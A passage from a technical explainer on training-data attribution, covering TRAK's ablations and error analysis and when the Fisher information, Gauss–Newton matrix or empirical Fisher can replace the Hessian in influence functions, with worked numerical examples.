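TRAK computes the scores of all training examples at once as φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀQ, where Q is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 − pᵢ. The projected gradient of the loss on training example i is −(1 − pᵢ)φᵢ, so this expression has the same form as an influence function, with ΦᵀΦ, a Gauss–Newton type of matrix, in place of the Hessian.

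Multiplying P by a nonzero constant doesn't change the score, because the inverse of ΦᵀΦ cancels the constant. The formula needs no damping as long as the k columns of Φ are linearly independent, since ΦᵀΦ is then invertible. This requires k to be no larger than n, the number of training examples.

Without R, an example with p = 0.99 gets the same weight in the matrix as one with p = 0.5. In the ten-example model, where all the weights were 0.16, dropping R would only multiply every score by 0.16. In a network whose probabilities are near 0 or 1 for most of its training data, dropping R can change the matrix a lot.

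The fourth step averages over M models, each trained on a different random subset of the data. TRAK draws a new projection matrix for every model and averages the two factors of the score separately:

(average of φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ) · (average of Q)

Averaging reduces the effect of random seeds, and using subsets helps with redundant data. If the nightclub question again appears twice in the training set and each subset holds half the data, about half of the subsets that contain one copy lack the other, so the remaining copy's influence is no longer hidden. The subsets also bring the score closer to what the LDS measures. TRAK's fourth step estimates an example's leave-one-out effect averaged over random subsets, which is approximately the difference in average output between models whose subset contains the example and models whose subset lacks it.

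The Newton formula strictly applies only to examples that a model was trained on. But Park and colleagues got slightly better scores when each model contributed to the scores of all training examples, including those outside its subset.

The last step, soft-thresholding, moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.2, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become 0.7, 0 and −0.3. TRAK includes this step because Ilyas and colleagues had found that most predictions depend on only a few training examples. Park and colleagues chose λ separately for each query so that the same number of scores stayed non-zero. For ImageNet, which has about 1,300 training images per class, they kept 1,000. Thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on their two two-class tasks.

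### Which parts of TRAK matter

Park and colleagues tested the parts of the formula on CIFAR-2, the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, with k = 2,000 and no thresholding.

| Version of the score | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.499 |
| With the leverage denominator | 0.499 |
| With R and the leverage denominator | 0.430 |
| With R only | 0.403 |
| Averaging complete scores, not the two factors | 0.416 |
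| Without 1 − p | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The inverse matrix matters most by far. Without it, the score reduces to a dot product of projected gradients multiplied by 1 − p, and the LDS is close to zero.

Including R lowers the LDS by almost 0.1, although Park and colleagues say in the main text that R and the leverage denominator both have little effect. The denominator does have little effect when R is absent. The complete Newton formula does worse than the simplified one, despite its better theoretical justification. This may be because most weights in R are close to zero in a well-trained network, so the matrix depends on a few uncertain examples and its inverse becomes unstable.

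The leverage denominator may make no difference because it is nearly the same for every example. With 2,000 projected dimensions and 10,000 training images, the average leverage in the Newton formula is 0.2. If individual leverages are close to this average, the denominator divides all the scores by about 0.8, which does not change the LDS.

Averaging over more models raised the LDS on CIFAR-2 from 0.096 with one model to 0.203 with five and about 0.5 with 100. Averaging the models' kernels first and computing one set of scores from the result gave only 0.120, so a collection of linearized models seems to describe the network's behaviour much better than a single average one.

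Training 100 models takes a lot of compute, and Park and colleagues found two ways to reduce it. On CIFAR-10, taking 100 checkpoints from five training runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. Stopping training early also worked reasonably well. With k = 1,000, the LDS was 0.265 after 10 epochs and 0.308 after 25, but only 0.100 after one.

Increasing k improves the scores at first, because a projection to more dimensions preserves dot products more accurately, but beyond a certain point the LDS falls. Park and colleagues suggest that a small k acts as regularization, which would make it an indirect substitute for damping. The best k increases with the number of models averaged.

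"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" also tests TRAK with the activations in the network's last hidden layer in place of the full gradients, which is equivalent to taking gradients only for the final layer. The LDS fell from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2, from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on the question-answering task. The paper computes influence functions for only the last layer, because the solver diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. On the question-answering task, the influence functions scored about 0.19, almost the same as TRAK restricted to that layer, so at least part of TRAK's advantage there comes from using the whole network.

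### How much error each step adds

The ablations show which version of TRAK works best on average, but not how far an individual score is from the true leave-one-out effect. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, derive the size of the error at each step for large models and datasets. They compare two extreme cases. In one, the query is the training example itself, which should have a large effect on its own output. In the other, the query is independent of the training data, so each training example should have little effect on the output.

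Let d be the number of parameters and B the length of the true parameter vector, which generated the data. Tong and colleagues scale the inputs so that the model's outputs stay moderate when B is large. The table gives orders of magnitude, omitting constants and slowly growing factors.

| Quantity | Query is the training example | Query is independent |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from linearizing | B²/n | B/n |
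| Error from taking one Newton step | B²/n^1.5 | B/n^1.5 |
| Score after projection | (B²/n) · (k/d) | (B/n) · √(k/d) |

The error from the Newton step shrinks relative to the effect as n grows, so it hardly matters in a large dataset. The linearization error stays of the same order as the effect itself, so the scores can easily rank two training examples with true effects of 3 and 2 in the wrong order.

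Linearization is less of a problem for a training example whose effect is many times larger than the others', because the error is large only where the true effect is also large. For queries independent of the example, both the effect and the error are smaller by a factor of B, so the linearized scores still separate these queries from the ones the example strongly affects. If the query's input and the training example's input have correlation α, the effect and the error are both multiplied by about α, until they are as small as they are for independent queries.

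Random projection makes it harder to distinguish a gradient's dot product with itself from its dot product with an unrelated gradient. Projecting a vector from d dimensions to k keeps about k/d of its squared length, so the gradient's dot product with itself falls to about k/d of its original value. The dot product of two unrelated gradients is small because its terms have random signs and mostly cancel, and projection reduces its typical size less, to about √(k/d) of the original. The ratio of the first dot product to the second therefore falls from about B to about B√(k/d), so k must be much larger than d/B² to keep the two distinguishable.

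Tong and colleagues checked this in a simulated task with three classes, 100 input features and 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of training examples' effects on themselves by the 95th percentile of their effects on independent queries. A ratio above 1 means the two groups barely overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true effects and 1.49 after linearizing and taking the Newton step. It was 1.11 with projection to half the dimensions, 0.89 with projection to a quarter and 0.42 with projection to a tenth.

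In the same simulation, linearizing made the 95th percentile about 1.8 times too large in both groups. An error that multiplies all scores by roughly the same factor harms a ranking much less than its size suggests, and the linearized scores kept much of the order. A test on CIFAR-10 also shows this. Tong and colleagues trained a linear classifier with 1,800 parameters and compared the true and estimated effects of 100 training images on each of 100 test images.

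| Approximation | Test images with the correct top training image | With the correct top three, in order | Average overlap of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearized | 74 | 24 | 77% |
| Plus one Newton step | 75 | 24 | 77% |
| Plus projection to 1,350 dimensions | 68 | 13 | 58% |
| Plus projection to 900 | 44 | 8 | 47% |
| Plus projection to 450 | 26 | 2 | 34% |

None of the approximations put the top ten images in the right order for any test image. But even the strongest projection kept some useful information, because its overlap was higher than the 10% expected from picking ten of the 100 images at random.

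Park and colleagues' experiments on real networks are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, they compared TRAK scores from 100 models with scores that Ilyas and colleagues fitted to the outputs of retrained models. Among training images with non-zero fitted scores, the rank correlation was only 0.26. Yet TRAK is good at finding groups of examples that affect a model's output. Park and colleagues took an image and its caption, removed the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores for that pair (less than 0.5% of the training set), and retrained CLIP. The similarity CLIP assigned to the pair fell by 0.36, compared with 0.11 when they removed the 400 examples that CLIP placed closest to the pair. In a language model trained on short encyclopedia passages, removing the passages with the highest TRAK scores for a set of facts reduced accuracy on those facts by 34%, at least twice as much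 as removing the passages that state them.

Averaging and thresholding also help separate strong effects from weak ones. According to Tong and colleagues, averaging complete scores over M independent models reduces the scores for independent queries by a factor of √M and leaves those in the other case at about the same size. The condition then requires Mk, rather than k alone, to be much larger than d/B². TRAK instead averages the two factors separately, which introduces a bias that more models do not remove, but the bias is too small to destroy the separation. On CIFAR-2, separate averaging gave a higher LDS than averaging complete scores. A threshold of order B/n removes most scores that are no larger than those of unrelated examples.

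Tong and colleagues' main theorems cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples. For larger models, they outline a version with a penalty on parameter size but don't prove all the results. They also analyse the complete Newton formula, with R and the leverage denominator, not the simplified one TRAK uses.

The theorems also assume that the data come from the model being fitted, that the inputs have no extreme outliers and that the Hessian is well conditioned, meaning that its largest and smallest curvatures are similar in size. Tong and colleagues verify the conditions that the theorems place on the model for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer. The theorems further require the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output to stay above some fixed positive number. For the logistic loss that derivative is p(1 − p), which is almost zero wherever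 a network is nearly certain of a training label, as deep networks often are.

The language model that Park and colleagues trained on 1.56 million encyclopedia passages is well outside this range. It had about 300 million parameters, and they used k = 4,000 and ten models. If the condition on Mk applied to this model, B² would have to be far above 7,500, but no one has yet proved whether the condition applies.

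## Why the Fisher information can replace the Hessian under maximum likelihood

TRAK builds its curvature matrix from gradients alone. When the loss is −log p, as it is for most classifiers and language models, a matrix of this kind can replace the Hessian because the Fisher information matrix, F, equals both an average of products of first derivatives and an average of second derivatives.

Let p(y|x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to label y for input x, and let s(y, x) = ∇log p(y|x). Statisticians call s the score, but here that word always means an attribution score. The gradient of the loss on training example i is −s(yᵢ, xᵢ). The Fisher information matrix is

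F = (1/n) Σᵢ E[s(y, xᵢ) s(y, xᵢ)ᵀ], with y drawn from p(·|xᵢ)

The Fisher information uses inputs from the training set and labels drawn from the model. For a classifier, the expectation over labels is a sum over the classes, each weighted by the probability the model gives it, so the training label for xᵢ isn't used.

### Proving the information matrix equality

Take one input x and differentiate the log-likelihood twice.

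1. The first derivative is ∇log p = ∇p/p, which is s.
2. By the quotient rule, the second derivative is ∇²log p = ∇²p/p − ssᵀ.
3. Average both sides over labels drawn from the model. Each label has weight p, which cancels the p in the denominator, so the first term on the right becomes Σ ∇²p, summed over the labels.
4. Exchange the sum and the derivatives. The probabilities add up to 1 for every θ, so Σ ∇²p = ∇²(Σ p) = ∇²1 = 0.
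5. This leaves E[−∇²log p] = E[ssᵀ].

When we average both sides over the training inputs, the right side becomes F and the left side becomes the expected Hessian of the average loss if the labels were drawn from the model.

Only Step 3 requires the labels to be drawn from the model's distribution p. If they followed some other distribution q, the first term would be Σ (q/p)∇²p, which need not be zero. Step 4 exchanges the derivative and the expectation. This is valid with finitely many classes, but for continuous labels the expectation is an integral and the exchange can fail. *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* (Golden, Henley and colleagues, 2016) lists conditions that permit the exchange, chiefly that integrable functions bound the log-likelihood and its derivatives.

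Step 4 fails, for example, when y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ. Then p = 1/θ, so the squared slope of log p is 1/θ², and minus the second derivative of log p is −1/θ². The two have opposite signs because changing θ also moves the edge of the range.

We can check the equality with a model from genetics. A person shows a recessive trait only if both copies of a gene are recessive. If a fraction θ of all copies are recessive, the probability of the trait is θ². Let θ be 0.5.

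| | Trait | No trait | Average with the model's probabilities | Average if half the people show the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the model | 0.25 | 0.75 | | |
| Squared slope of log p | 16 | 1.78 | 5.33 | 8.89 |
| Minus the second derivative | 8 | 4.44 | 5.33 | 6.22 |

### From the model's labels to the real ones

The equality holds at every θ for any regular model, however badly the model fits. It says nothing yet about H, which uses the labels in the training set. In Martens (2014), *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, F and H appear as averages of the same second derivatives, with labels from the model in one and from the data in the other. (Both formulas there have a stray minus sign.)

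For H to be close to F, the observed labels must be nearly interchangeable with labels sampled from the model. This requires the model to be well specified, meaning that the real labels follow p(y|x) for some parameters θ*. The fitted parameters must also be near θ*, and there must be enough data for the average over observed labels to be close to its expectation.

F must approximate H closely because the score uses the inverse, so even a small error can change the score substantially where the curvature is low. In the earlier two-parameter model, H had curvatures of 10 and 0.1. Suppose F overestimates both by 0.05. Training example A has its gradient in the steep direction, and its score stays at about 0.30. B has its gradient in the flat direction, and its score falls from 10 to 6.7.

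### The Fisher form of the score

With F as the curvature matrix, the attribution score becomes

score of training example i = −(1/n) · ∇f(query)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(i) = (1/n) · ∇f(query)ᵀ F⁻¹ s(yᵢ, xᵢ)

This extends the classical influence function of a maximum-likelihood estimator from the parameters to the query. Ting and Brochu (2017), in *Optimal Sub-sampling with Influence Functions*, give the standard version, in which ψ(z) is the rate at which the fitted parameters change as a data point z gains weight. The stationarity condition gives ψ(z) = H⁻¹s(z). They define ψ for a whole distribution instead of a training set, so H is the average Hessian under that distribution. If the distribution belongs to the model, H equals the Fisher information F, so ψ(z) = F⁻¹s(z). Ting and Brochu state this formula only for correctly specified and sufficiently regular models.

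The Fisher form can work where the Hessian formula fails. Suppose the density of the data is ½e^(−|x − θ|), which has a corner at θ. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then the median. Away from the corner the log-likelihood is a straight line, so every second derivative in H is zero and H can't be inverted. But s is 1 for points above θ and −1 for points below, so F is 1 and F⁻¹s = ±1, which is the correct influence function of the median. F works here because it equals the curvature of the average loss over the whole distribution, which is smooth even though the individual losses have corners. Koh and Liang's first attempt failed with the hinge loss, which has the same kind of corner, but F couldn't replace H there because the hinge loss isn't the negative logarithm of a probability.

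### How the swap entered data attribution

Ting and Brochu wanted to train on a small part of a large dataset, not to explain predictions. They proposed picking each example with probability proportional to the length of ψ. They estimated F by averaging products of gradients at the observed labels, which gives the empirical Fisher.

In *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) looked for small sets of training examples that best account for a whole set of test predictions. They measured the similarity of two examples under the model with the Fisher kernel, sᵢᵀF⁻¹sⱼ, which Jaakkola and Haussler had introduced two decades earlier. Apart from sign and the factor 1/n, this kernel is the Fisher form of the influence of one example on another's loss. Khanna and colleagues concluded that influence functions are a special case of their method when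 the loss is −log p, and that the Hessian is redundant because first derivatives suffice.

This conclusion doesn't follow from their argument. They state the equivalence for what they call the practical Fisher kernel, which replaces F with the identity matrix. That kernel is a plain dot product of gradients, which ranked A and B in the opposite order to the influence function in the two-parameter model. Only the full kernel could match the influence function, and only where F equals H. They kept F in their experiments because dropping it significantly affected performance.

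The proof also has a gap. It takes the total gradient of the training loss, which is zero at the fitted parameters, and differentiates that equation with respect to θ. But the gradient is zero only at that point, so its derivative there need not be zero. The derivative is n times the Hessian, so the step amounts to assuming that H = 0. The model that fits a mean to 1, 2, 3 and 6 is a counterexample. Its loss, ½(θ − x)², is −log p for a normal distribution with variance 1, up to a constant. At θ = 3 the gradients are 2, 1, 0 and −3, which sum to zero, yet H is 1. The average of their squares, which the proof seems meant to derive, is 3.5.

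*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) puts F⁻¹ directly into the influence score and credits Ting and Brochu for it. The main text presents the formula as a general property of maximum likelihood. Only an appendix gives the condition that the labels follow the model's distribution, and it adds that F and H returned similar examples in practice. *Integrated Influence* (2025) gives a different condition, that the expected Hessian equals F "for optimal models". Optimality isn't enough, because even the best parameters may not make the model match the labels' true distribution.

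RelatIF also uses F for a purpose the Hessian can't serve. Barshan and colleagues noticed that influence functions tend to return the same few outliers and mislabelled examples for many queries, because these examples have large gradients and affect the model's predictions generally. They therefore asked which training example could change the query's loss most while keeping the overall change to the model within a fixed limit.

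Changing the weight of example i by ε changes the loss on any example with gradient −s by about −ε·sᵀF⁻¹sᵢ. Square this and average over labels drawn from the model. The result is ε²·sᵢᵀF⁻¹E[ssᵀ]F⁻¹sᵢ, and since E[ssᵀ] is F, it cancels one of the inverses and leaves ε²·sᵢᵀF⁻¹sᵢ. A limit on the average squared change thus limits ε to a multiple of 1/√(sᵢᵀF⁻¹sᵢ). The relative influence of example i is

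(influence on the query) / √(sᵢᵀF⁻¹sᵢ)

No terms would cancel if H⁻¹ replaced F⁻¹. Making an example's gradient five times as long multiplies its influence by five but leaves its relative influence unchanged, so outliers no longer score higher just because their gradients are large.

Barshan and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression for handwritten digits. Across 10,000 test images, only 2,704 different training images ranked first as the most helpful under ordinary influence functions, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.17. Under relative influence, 8,776 different training images ranked first, and the average probability was 0.94. The researchers then retrained the model without the top-ranked example for each of 100 test images.

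| Average change after retraining | Influence | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the test image | 0.0106 | 0.0086 |
| Parameters (length of the change) | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| Training losses (root of summed squares) | 0.879 | 0.068 |

The examples that relative influence picked affected the query about as much, given standard errors of over 0.002, and affected everything else far less. Whether that makes them better depends on the purpose, since someone looking for bad data wants the outliers.

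### What the Fisher offers in exchange

F needs only first derivatives of the network. To multiply F by a vector v, an implementation can take the dot product of v with each gradient s, multiply s by the result and average. Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, estimate that one such product inside LiSSA takes about three evaluations of the model, compared with four for the Hessian. The time saved in their experiments varied more than this estimate suggests. On pictures of planes and cars from CIFAR-10, scoring took 283 seconds with F and 311 with the Hessian for a small convolutional network, and 638 seconds with F and 1,501 with the Hessian for ResNet-18.

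The scores from F and H were close. Lev and Wilson show the training images with the highest and lowest scores for three misclassified test images per network, and these training images were the same with F as with H. For the small network, the scores differed by less than 3%. For ResNet-18, the scores from F were 3% to 14% smaller than those from H.

F also never has negative curvature, because its curvature in any direction v is vᵀFv = E[(sᵀv)²], an average of squares. Using F therefore removes the sign flips that negative curvature causes in a score. Lev and Wilson estimated the test loss of a network with 30,000 hidden units and almost no weight decay by predicting how the network would change if each fifth of its training data were removed in turn. Their estimates were unusable with H but followed the true loss with F.

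F still needs damping because it can have zero curvature in some directions. For each CIFAR-10 image, the loss gradients for the ten possible labels, weighted by the model's probabilities, sum to zero, so the image contributes at most nine independent directions to F. The 50,000 training images together contribute at most 450,000. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so F has zero curvature in the great majority of directions.

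The third advantage concerns meaning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. As Martens shows, if the parameters move by a small step d, the KL divergence between the new and old predictions is about ½dᵀFd. The step −εF⁻¹∇L(i) is therefore the one that minimises

ε·∇L(i)ᵀd + ½dᵀFd

With ε = −1/n, this makes the model worse on example i while changing its predictions on the training inputs as little as possible. The PBRF is defined by nearly the same trade-off, since for a classifier with this loss its Bregman divergence is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. So using F is justified even if it isn't close to H, as long as the reader wants the score to measure the effect of this kind of change.

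Because the KL divergence depends only on predictions, the attribution score computed with the Fisher information doesn't change if we describe the same model with different parameters. For example, measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres rescales one entry of every gradient, and F⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. Plain dot products of gradients change with the units, and Ting and Brochu point out the same defect in sampling by gradient length. With the Hessian, the score is unchanged by nonlinear changes of parameters only where the total gradient is zero, and most networks are not trained to such a point.

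### When the model is wrong

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) shows that, under general conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to a well-defined limit θ* even if no parameters reproduce the real distribution of labels. At θ*, the model's predictions are as close as possible to the real distribution in KL divergence. Step 3 of the proof that F can replace H fails there because the labels don't come from the model. Even with more data, H converges to something other than F.

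Let H* be the average Hessian at θ* under the real distribution and M the average of ssᵀ under the same distribution. The error θ̂ − θ* is approximately the average of H*⁻¹sᵢ over the data, and the covariance of sᵢ is M. The covariance of θ̂ is therefore

H*⁻¹ M H*⁻¹ / n

This is the sandwich formula. *Likelihood theory* (Breheny, 2025) notes that when the model is correct, H* and M both equal the Fisher information F, so the formula reduces to F⁻¹/n.

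For attribution, the relevant term is H*⁻¹sᵢ, the influence function of a misspecified model. White's result leaves this formula intact but removes the justification for replacing its Hessian with F. The whole sandwich can't replace the Hessian either.

The error from replacing H with F depends on the model. In the example of estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the model assumes a variance of 1, but the variance of the data is 3.5. F⁻¹/n therefore understates the variance of the estimated mean by a factor of 3.5, which the sandwich estimator corrects. The attribution scores are still the same with either matrix, because the second derivative of this loss doesn't depend on the data, so H and F are both 1. Misspecification makes H and F differ only when the second derivative depends on the label. For many common losses, the exponential-family form of the likelihood means that the label affects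 the second derivative of the loss only through the second derivative of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters.

White also used the equality to test for misspecification: if estimates of H* and M differ by more than chance allows, the model is misspecified. Golden and colleagues report that the test was unstable, possibly because it compares so many matrix entries at once, and that this kept it from being widely used beyond linear regression for many years. They develop versions that compare a few summary numbers instead. For GPT-2 small, the original test would compare about 7.7 quadrillion entries, so it is not a practical way to show that a language model is well specified.

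Lev and Wilson bound the error of the Fisher form without assuming a correct model, but they assume a strongly convex loss. Part of their bound shrinks like 1/n². The part due to replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information shrinks only like 1/n, multiplied by a measure of how far the predictions are from the training labels. Removing one example also has an effect of order 1/n, so when a model fits its labels poorly, their bound allows an error as large as the effect.

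### Observed or expected information

Even when the model is correct, there is a case for using H rather than F. Statisticians call H at the fitted parameters the observed information and F the expected information. R. A. Fisher preferred the observed version for judging the precision of an estimate, and Efron and Hinkley argued for it in detail in 1978. Some samples are more informative than others, and H reflects how informative the actual sample is, whereas F averages over samples that might have occurred. Hirano and Iwase restate the central result for translation families, in which θ only shifts the distribution. In large samples, given how informative the sample is, the variance of the estimate is the reciprocal of the observed information. Diebold (2016), in *on superiority of observed information*, judges that the argument has held up.

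Efron and Hinkley studied the distance between an estimate and the truth, whereas an attribution score describes how one particular fit would change without one of its examples. The case for H is more direct for attribution, because deriving the score produces the Hessian of the actual training set, and F enters only as an estimate of that Hessian.

The Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, shows how far apart the two can be. Its density is 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)). For an observation with residual r = x − θ, minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood is

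2(1 − r²)/(1 + r²)²

This is positive for residuals between −1 and 1 and negative outside that range. Its average under the model is 0.5, as Imperial College London's *Worked Example* derives, so F is 0.5 whatever the data. Suppose there are 20 observations, ten at a fixed distance above θ and ten at the same distance below, and we want to know how much one of the upper observations raises θ.

| Residuals | H | F | Score with H | Score with F | True effect |
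|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| ±2 | −0.24 | 0.5 | −0.17 | 0.080 | about 1.8 |

In the first row, the centre is the maximum-likelihood estimate. The Hessian H gives nearly the right effect, but replacing it with the Fisher information F makes the effect almost twice as large as it should be, so the replacement can fail even when the parameters are optimal.

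In the second row, the centre is a low point of the likelihood between two peaks, each about 1.7 away. Training could stall there because the gradient is zero. Removing one upper observation makes the gradient nonzero, and further training moves the parameter to the peak on the lower side. F is positive and, unlike H, gives the correct sign for this change, but its estimate is more than 20 times too small because the centre is not a minimum of the loss.

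Half of all Cauchy residuals lie beyond ±1, so two observations at ±0.5 could easily occur by chance, which is the situation Efron and Hinkley had in mind. The chance that 20 observations all fall within ±1 is about one in a million, so the first row is better described as a case of a wrong model, the situation White considered.

If the data really are Cauchy, H varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.79/√n, which is 0.18 for 20 observations and 0.008 for 10,000. The Imperial College example also improves a rough estimate of θ with a single Newton step, once using the observed information and once using F. As n grows, the variance of both estimates approaches 2/n, the lowest the Fisher information allows.

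## The Gauss–Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher

Few neural networks are correct models of their data, so the argument from maximum likelihood rarely justifies replacing H with F. The generalized Gauss–Newton matrix (GGN), which appeared earlier as G in the PBRF, provides a better justification. For the most common losses it equals F, whatever the labels are, and it differs from H by a term we can write down.

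### Splitting the Hessian

A network turns an input into a list of outputs, u. In a classifier these are usually the logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Let r be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs; we call its entries the output errors. For squared error, r is the prediction minus the target. For softmax with the loss −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, r is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class.

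By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one example is Jᵀr. Both factors depend on the parameters, so differentiating again gives two terms:

∇²L = JᵀBJ + Σₖ rₖ∇²uₖ

Here B is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Averaging over the training set turns the left side into H and JᵀBJ into G. The remaining term is the residual, which multiplies each output's second derivatives by its error. If the outputs were linear in the parameters, their second derivatives would be zero and H would equal G.

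Squared error and the softmax loss are convex in the outputs, so G never has negative curvature, while the residual can have either sign. Martens also points out that each example adds only non-negative curvature to G, so contributions from different examples can't cancel. Part of the training set therefore gives a more reliable estimate of G than of H.

G also depends on what we count as the model's output. If we count the parameters, nothing is linearized and G equals H. For a classifier, we could count either the logits or the probabilities. The usual choice is the logits, which makes the softmax part of the loss, whose curvature G captures exactly.

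### Why the GGN equals the Fisher

Suppose the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family. This means that the log-likelihood has the form

log p(y|u) = uᵀT(y) − A(u) + log h(y)

where T and h depend only on the label and A makes the probabilities add up to 1. The label multiplies u but no higher power of it, so minus the second derivative with respect to u is ∇²A(u), which doesn't involve the label. The proof then takes four steps:

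1. Let q be the gradient of log p(y|u) with respect to u. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is s = Jᵀq.
2. J depends on the input but not on the label. F, the average of E[ssᵀ], is therefore the average of JᵀE[qqᵀ]J.
3. The information matrix equality holds for u as well as for θ, so E[qqᵀ] is the expected value of minus the second derivative of log p(y|u).
4. That second derivative is the same for every label, so its expected value equals B, its value at the observed label. F is therefore the average of JᵀBJ, which is G.

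For softmax, A is log Σ e^(uₖ), and its second derivatives form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the top-left entry is 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.21. If we instead draw labels from the model, the error on the first class is −0.3 with probability 0.7 and 0.7 with probability 0.3, so the average square is also 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. Squared error corresponds to a normal distribution with variance 1, for which A is u²/2 and B is 1, so F and G are both the average of JᵀJ.

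The derivation does not assume that the model is correct, so the equality holds even for an untrained network or one trained on shuffled labels. Heo and colleagues say this equality is why influence functions can use approximations developed for the Fisher information.

The equality can fail if the outputs aren't natural parameters. Martens gives the example of a network that predicts both the mean and the log variance of a normal distribution. If both outputs are 0 and the observation is 2, B has rows (1, 2) and (2, 2). Its determinant is −2, so it has a negative eigenvalue and the loss isn't convex in these outputs. The GGN then loses its main advantage over the Hessian, while F still has no negative curvature. The equality holds again if the network instead outputs the mean divided by the variance, and −1/2 divided by the variance.

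### When the residual is small

For the common losses, H − F is exactly the residual, so a wrong model makes F differ from H only when the residual is nonzero. In logistic regression the outputs are linear in the parameters, so the residual is zero and H, G and F are the same matrix, however badly the model fits. Something similar happens in very wide networks, whose outputs can stay close to linear in the parameters throughout training, although this requires a suitable initialization and a small learning rate (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025, *Better Hessians Matter*).

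The residual also shrinks if the errors do. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) proves that if no output has a curvature larger than β in any direction, the residual's largest curvature is at most β times the average total size of the output errors. (The paper states the bound with the left side squared, but its proof gives it without the square.) Even with large errors, the residual can be small if positive and negative errors cancel. This happens when the model is correct, meaning that the labels follow its predicted distribution.

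The residual's effect on attribution scores depends on its size relative to G. With squared error, G doesn't depend on the errors, so a close fit makes the residual negligible. With softmax, a close fit also shrinks G. In a two-class model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the error has size 0.01 and the corresponding weight in G, p(1 − p), is 0.0099. Fitting the labels more closely shrinks both at the same rate, so a classifier with almost no training error may still have a residual comparable to G. If the damping is much larger than both G and the residual, omitting the residual barely changes the scores.

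In the many networks that use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, H and the GGN can differ even where H exists. Martens concludes that they coincide there because ReLU consists of two straight lines, but Hong and colleagues give a counterexample with two weights, u = w₂·ReLU(w₁x). When w₁x is positive, u is linear in each weight separately, but its mixed second derivative isn't zero because the weights multiply each other.

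Suppose both weights and x are 1, the target is 3 and the loss is squared error. Then the output is 1, the error is −2, and the mixed second derivative of the output with respect to the two weights is 1.

| | Curvature of w₁ | Curvature of w₂ | Mixed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Hessian | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When both weights increase together, the curvature is 2 under the GGN and 0 under the Hessian. When one weight increases and the other decreases, these values swap. In general, the two matrices agree within each layer of a ReLU network but can differ in the entries that link layers. The network in this example is partway through training. When it reaches a minimum of the loss, the average mixed term is zero, but in larger networks with several inputs and outputs it usually isn't.

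### What the empirical Fisher measures

The empirical Fisher replaces the model's labels in F with the observed ones:

F̃ = (1/n) Σᵢ s(yᵢ, xᵢ) s(yᵢ, xᵢ)ᵀ

The empirical Fisher is the average outer product of the training gradients. Like F, it has no negative curvature and needs only first derivatives. It would be an estimate of F with one label per input if the model had generated the labels, but they come from the training data.

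The names cause confusion. Kunstner and colleagues explain that statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix that machine learning researchers call the Fisher, because its inputs come from data. Martens notes that people often mistake F̃ for the Fisher or the Gauss–Newton matrix. In data attribution, *LoRIF* describes a matrix built from the training examples' loss gradients as a damped Gauss–Newton matrix. Readers can tell these matrices apart by checking which labels the gradients use.

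F̃ can be far from F. Suppose 100 training examples share the same input, and a two-class model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99. Each example has a weight of 0.0099 in F, whatever its label. Its weight in F̃ is the squared error, which is 0.0001 for a yes and 0.9801 for a no. The table gives the totals for a model whose logit is linear in the parameters, so H equals F.

| Labels | H and F | Empirical Fisher |
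|---|---|---|
| 100 yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 99 yes, 1 no | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 90 yes, 10 no | 0.99 | 9.81 |

In the middle row the model is calibrated (its probabilities match how often each label occurs) and the matrices agree, although a single example accounts for 99% of the empirical Fisher, F̃. In the top row the model has fitted every label, and F̃ is 99 times too small. In the bottom row F̃ is about ten times too large, because the model is overconfident or some examples are mislabelled.

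In the earlier example of estimating a mean, H and F are 1 but F̃ is the variance of the data, 3.5. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the interplay between noise and curvature* that such a gap remains however large the sample is. They therefore avoid the name "empirical Fisher" and call F̃ a noise matrix, because it measures how much the gradient varies from example to example. In the sandwich formula for a wrong model, F̃ estimates the middle matrix, M, whereas an attribution score needs the outer one, H*.

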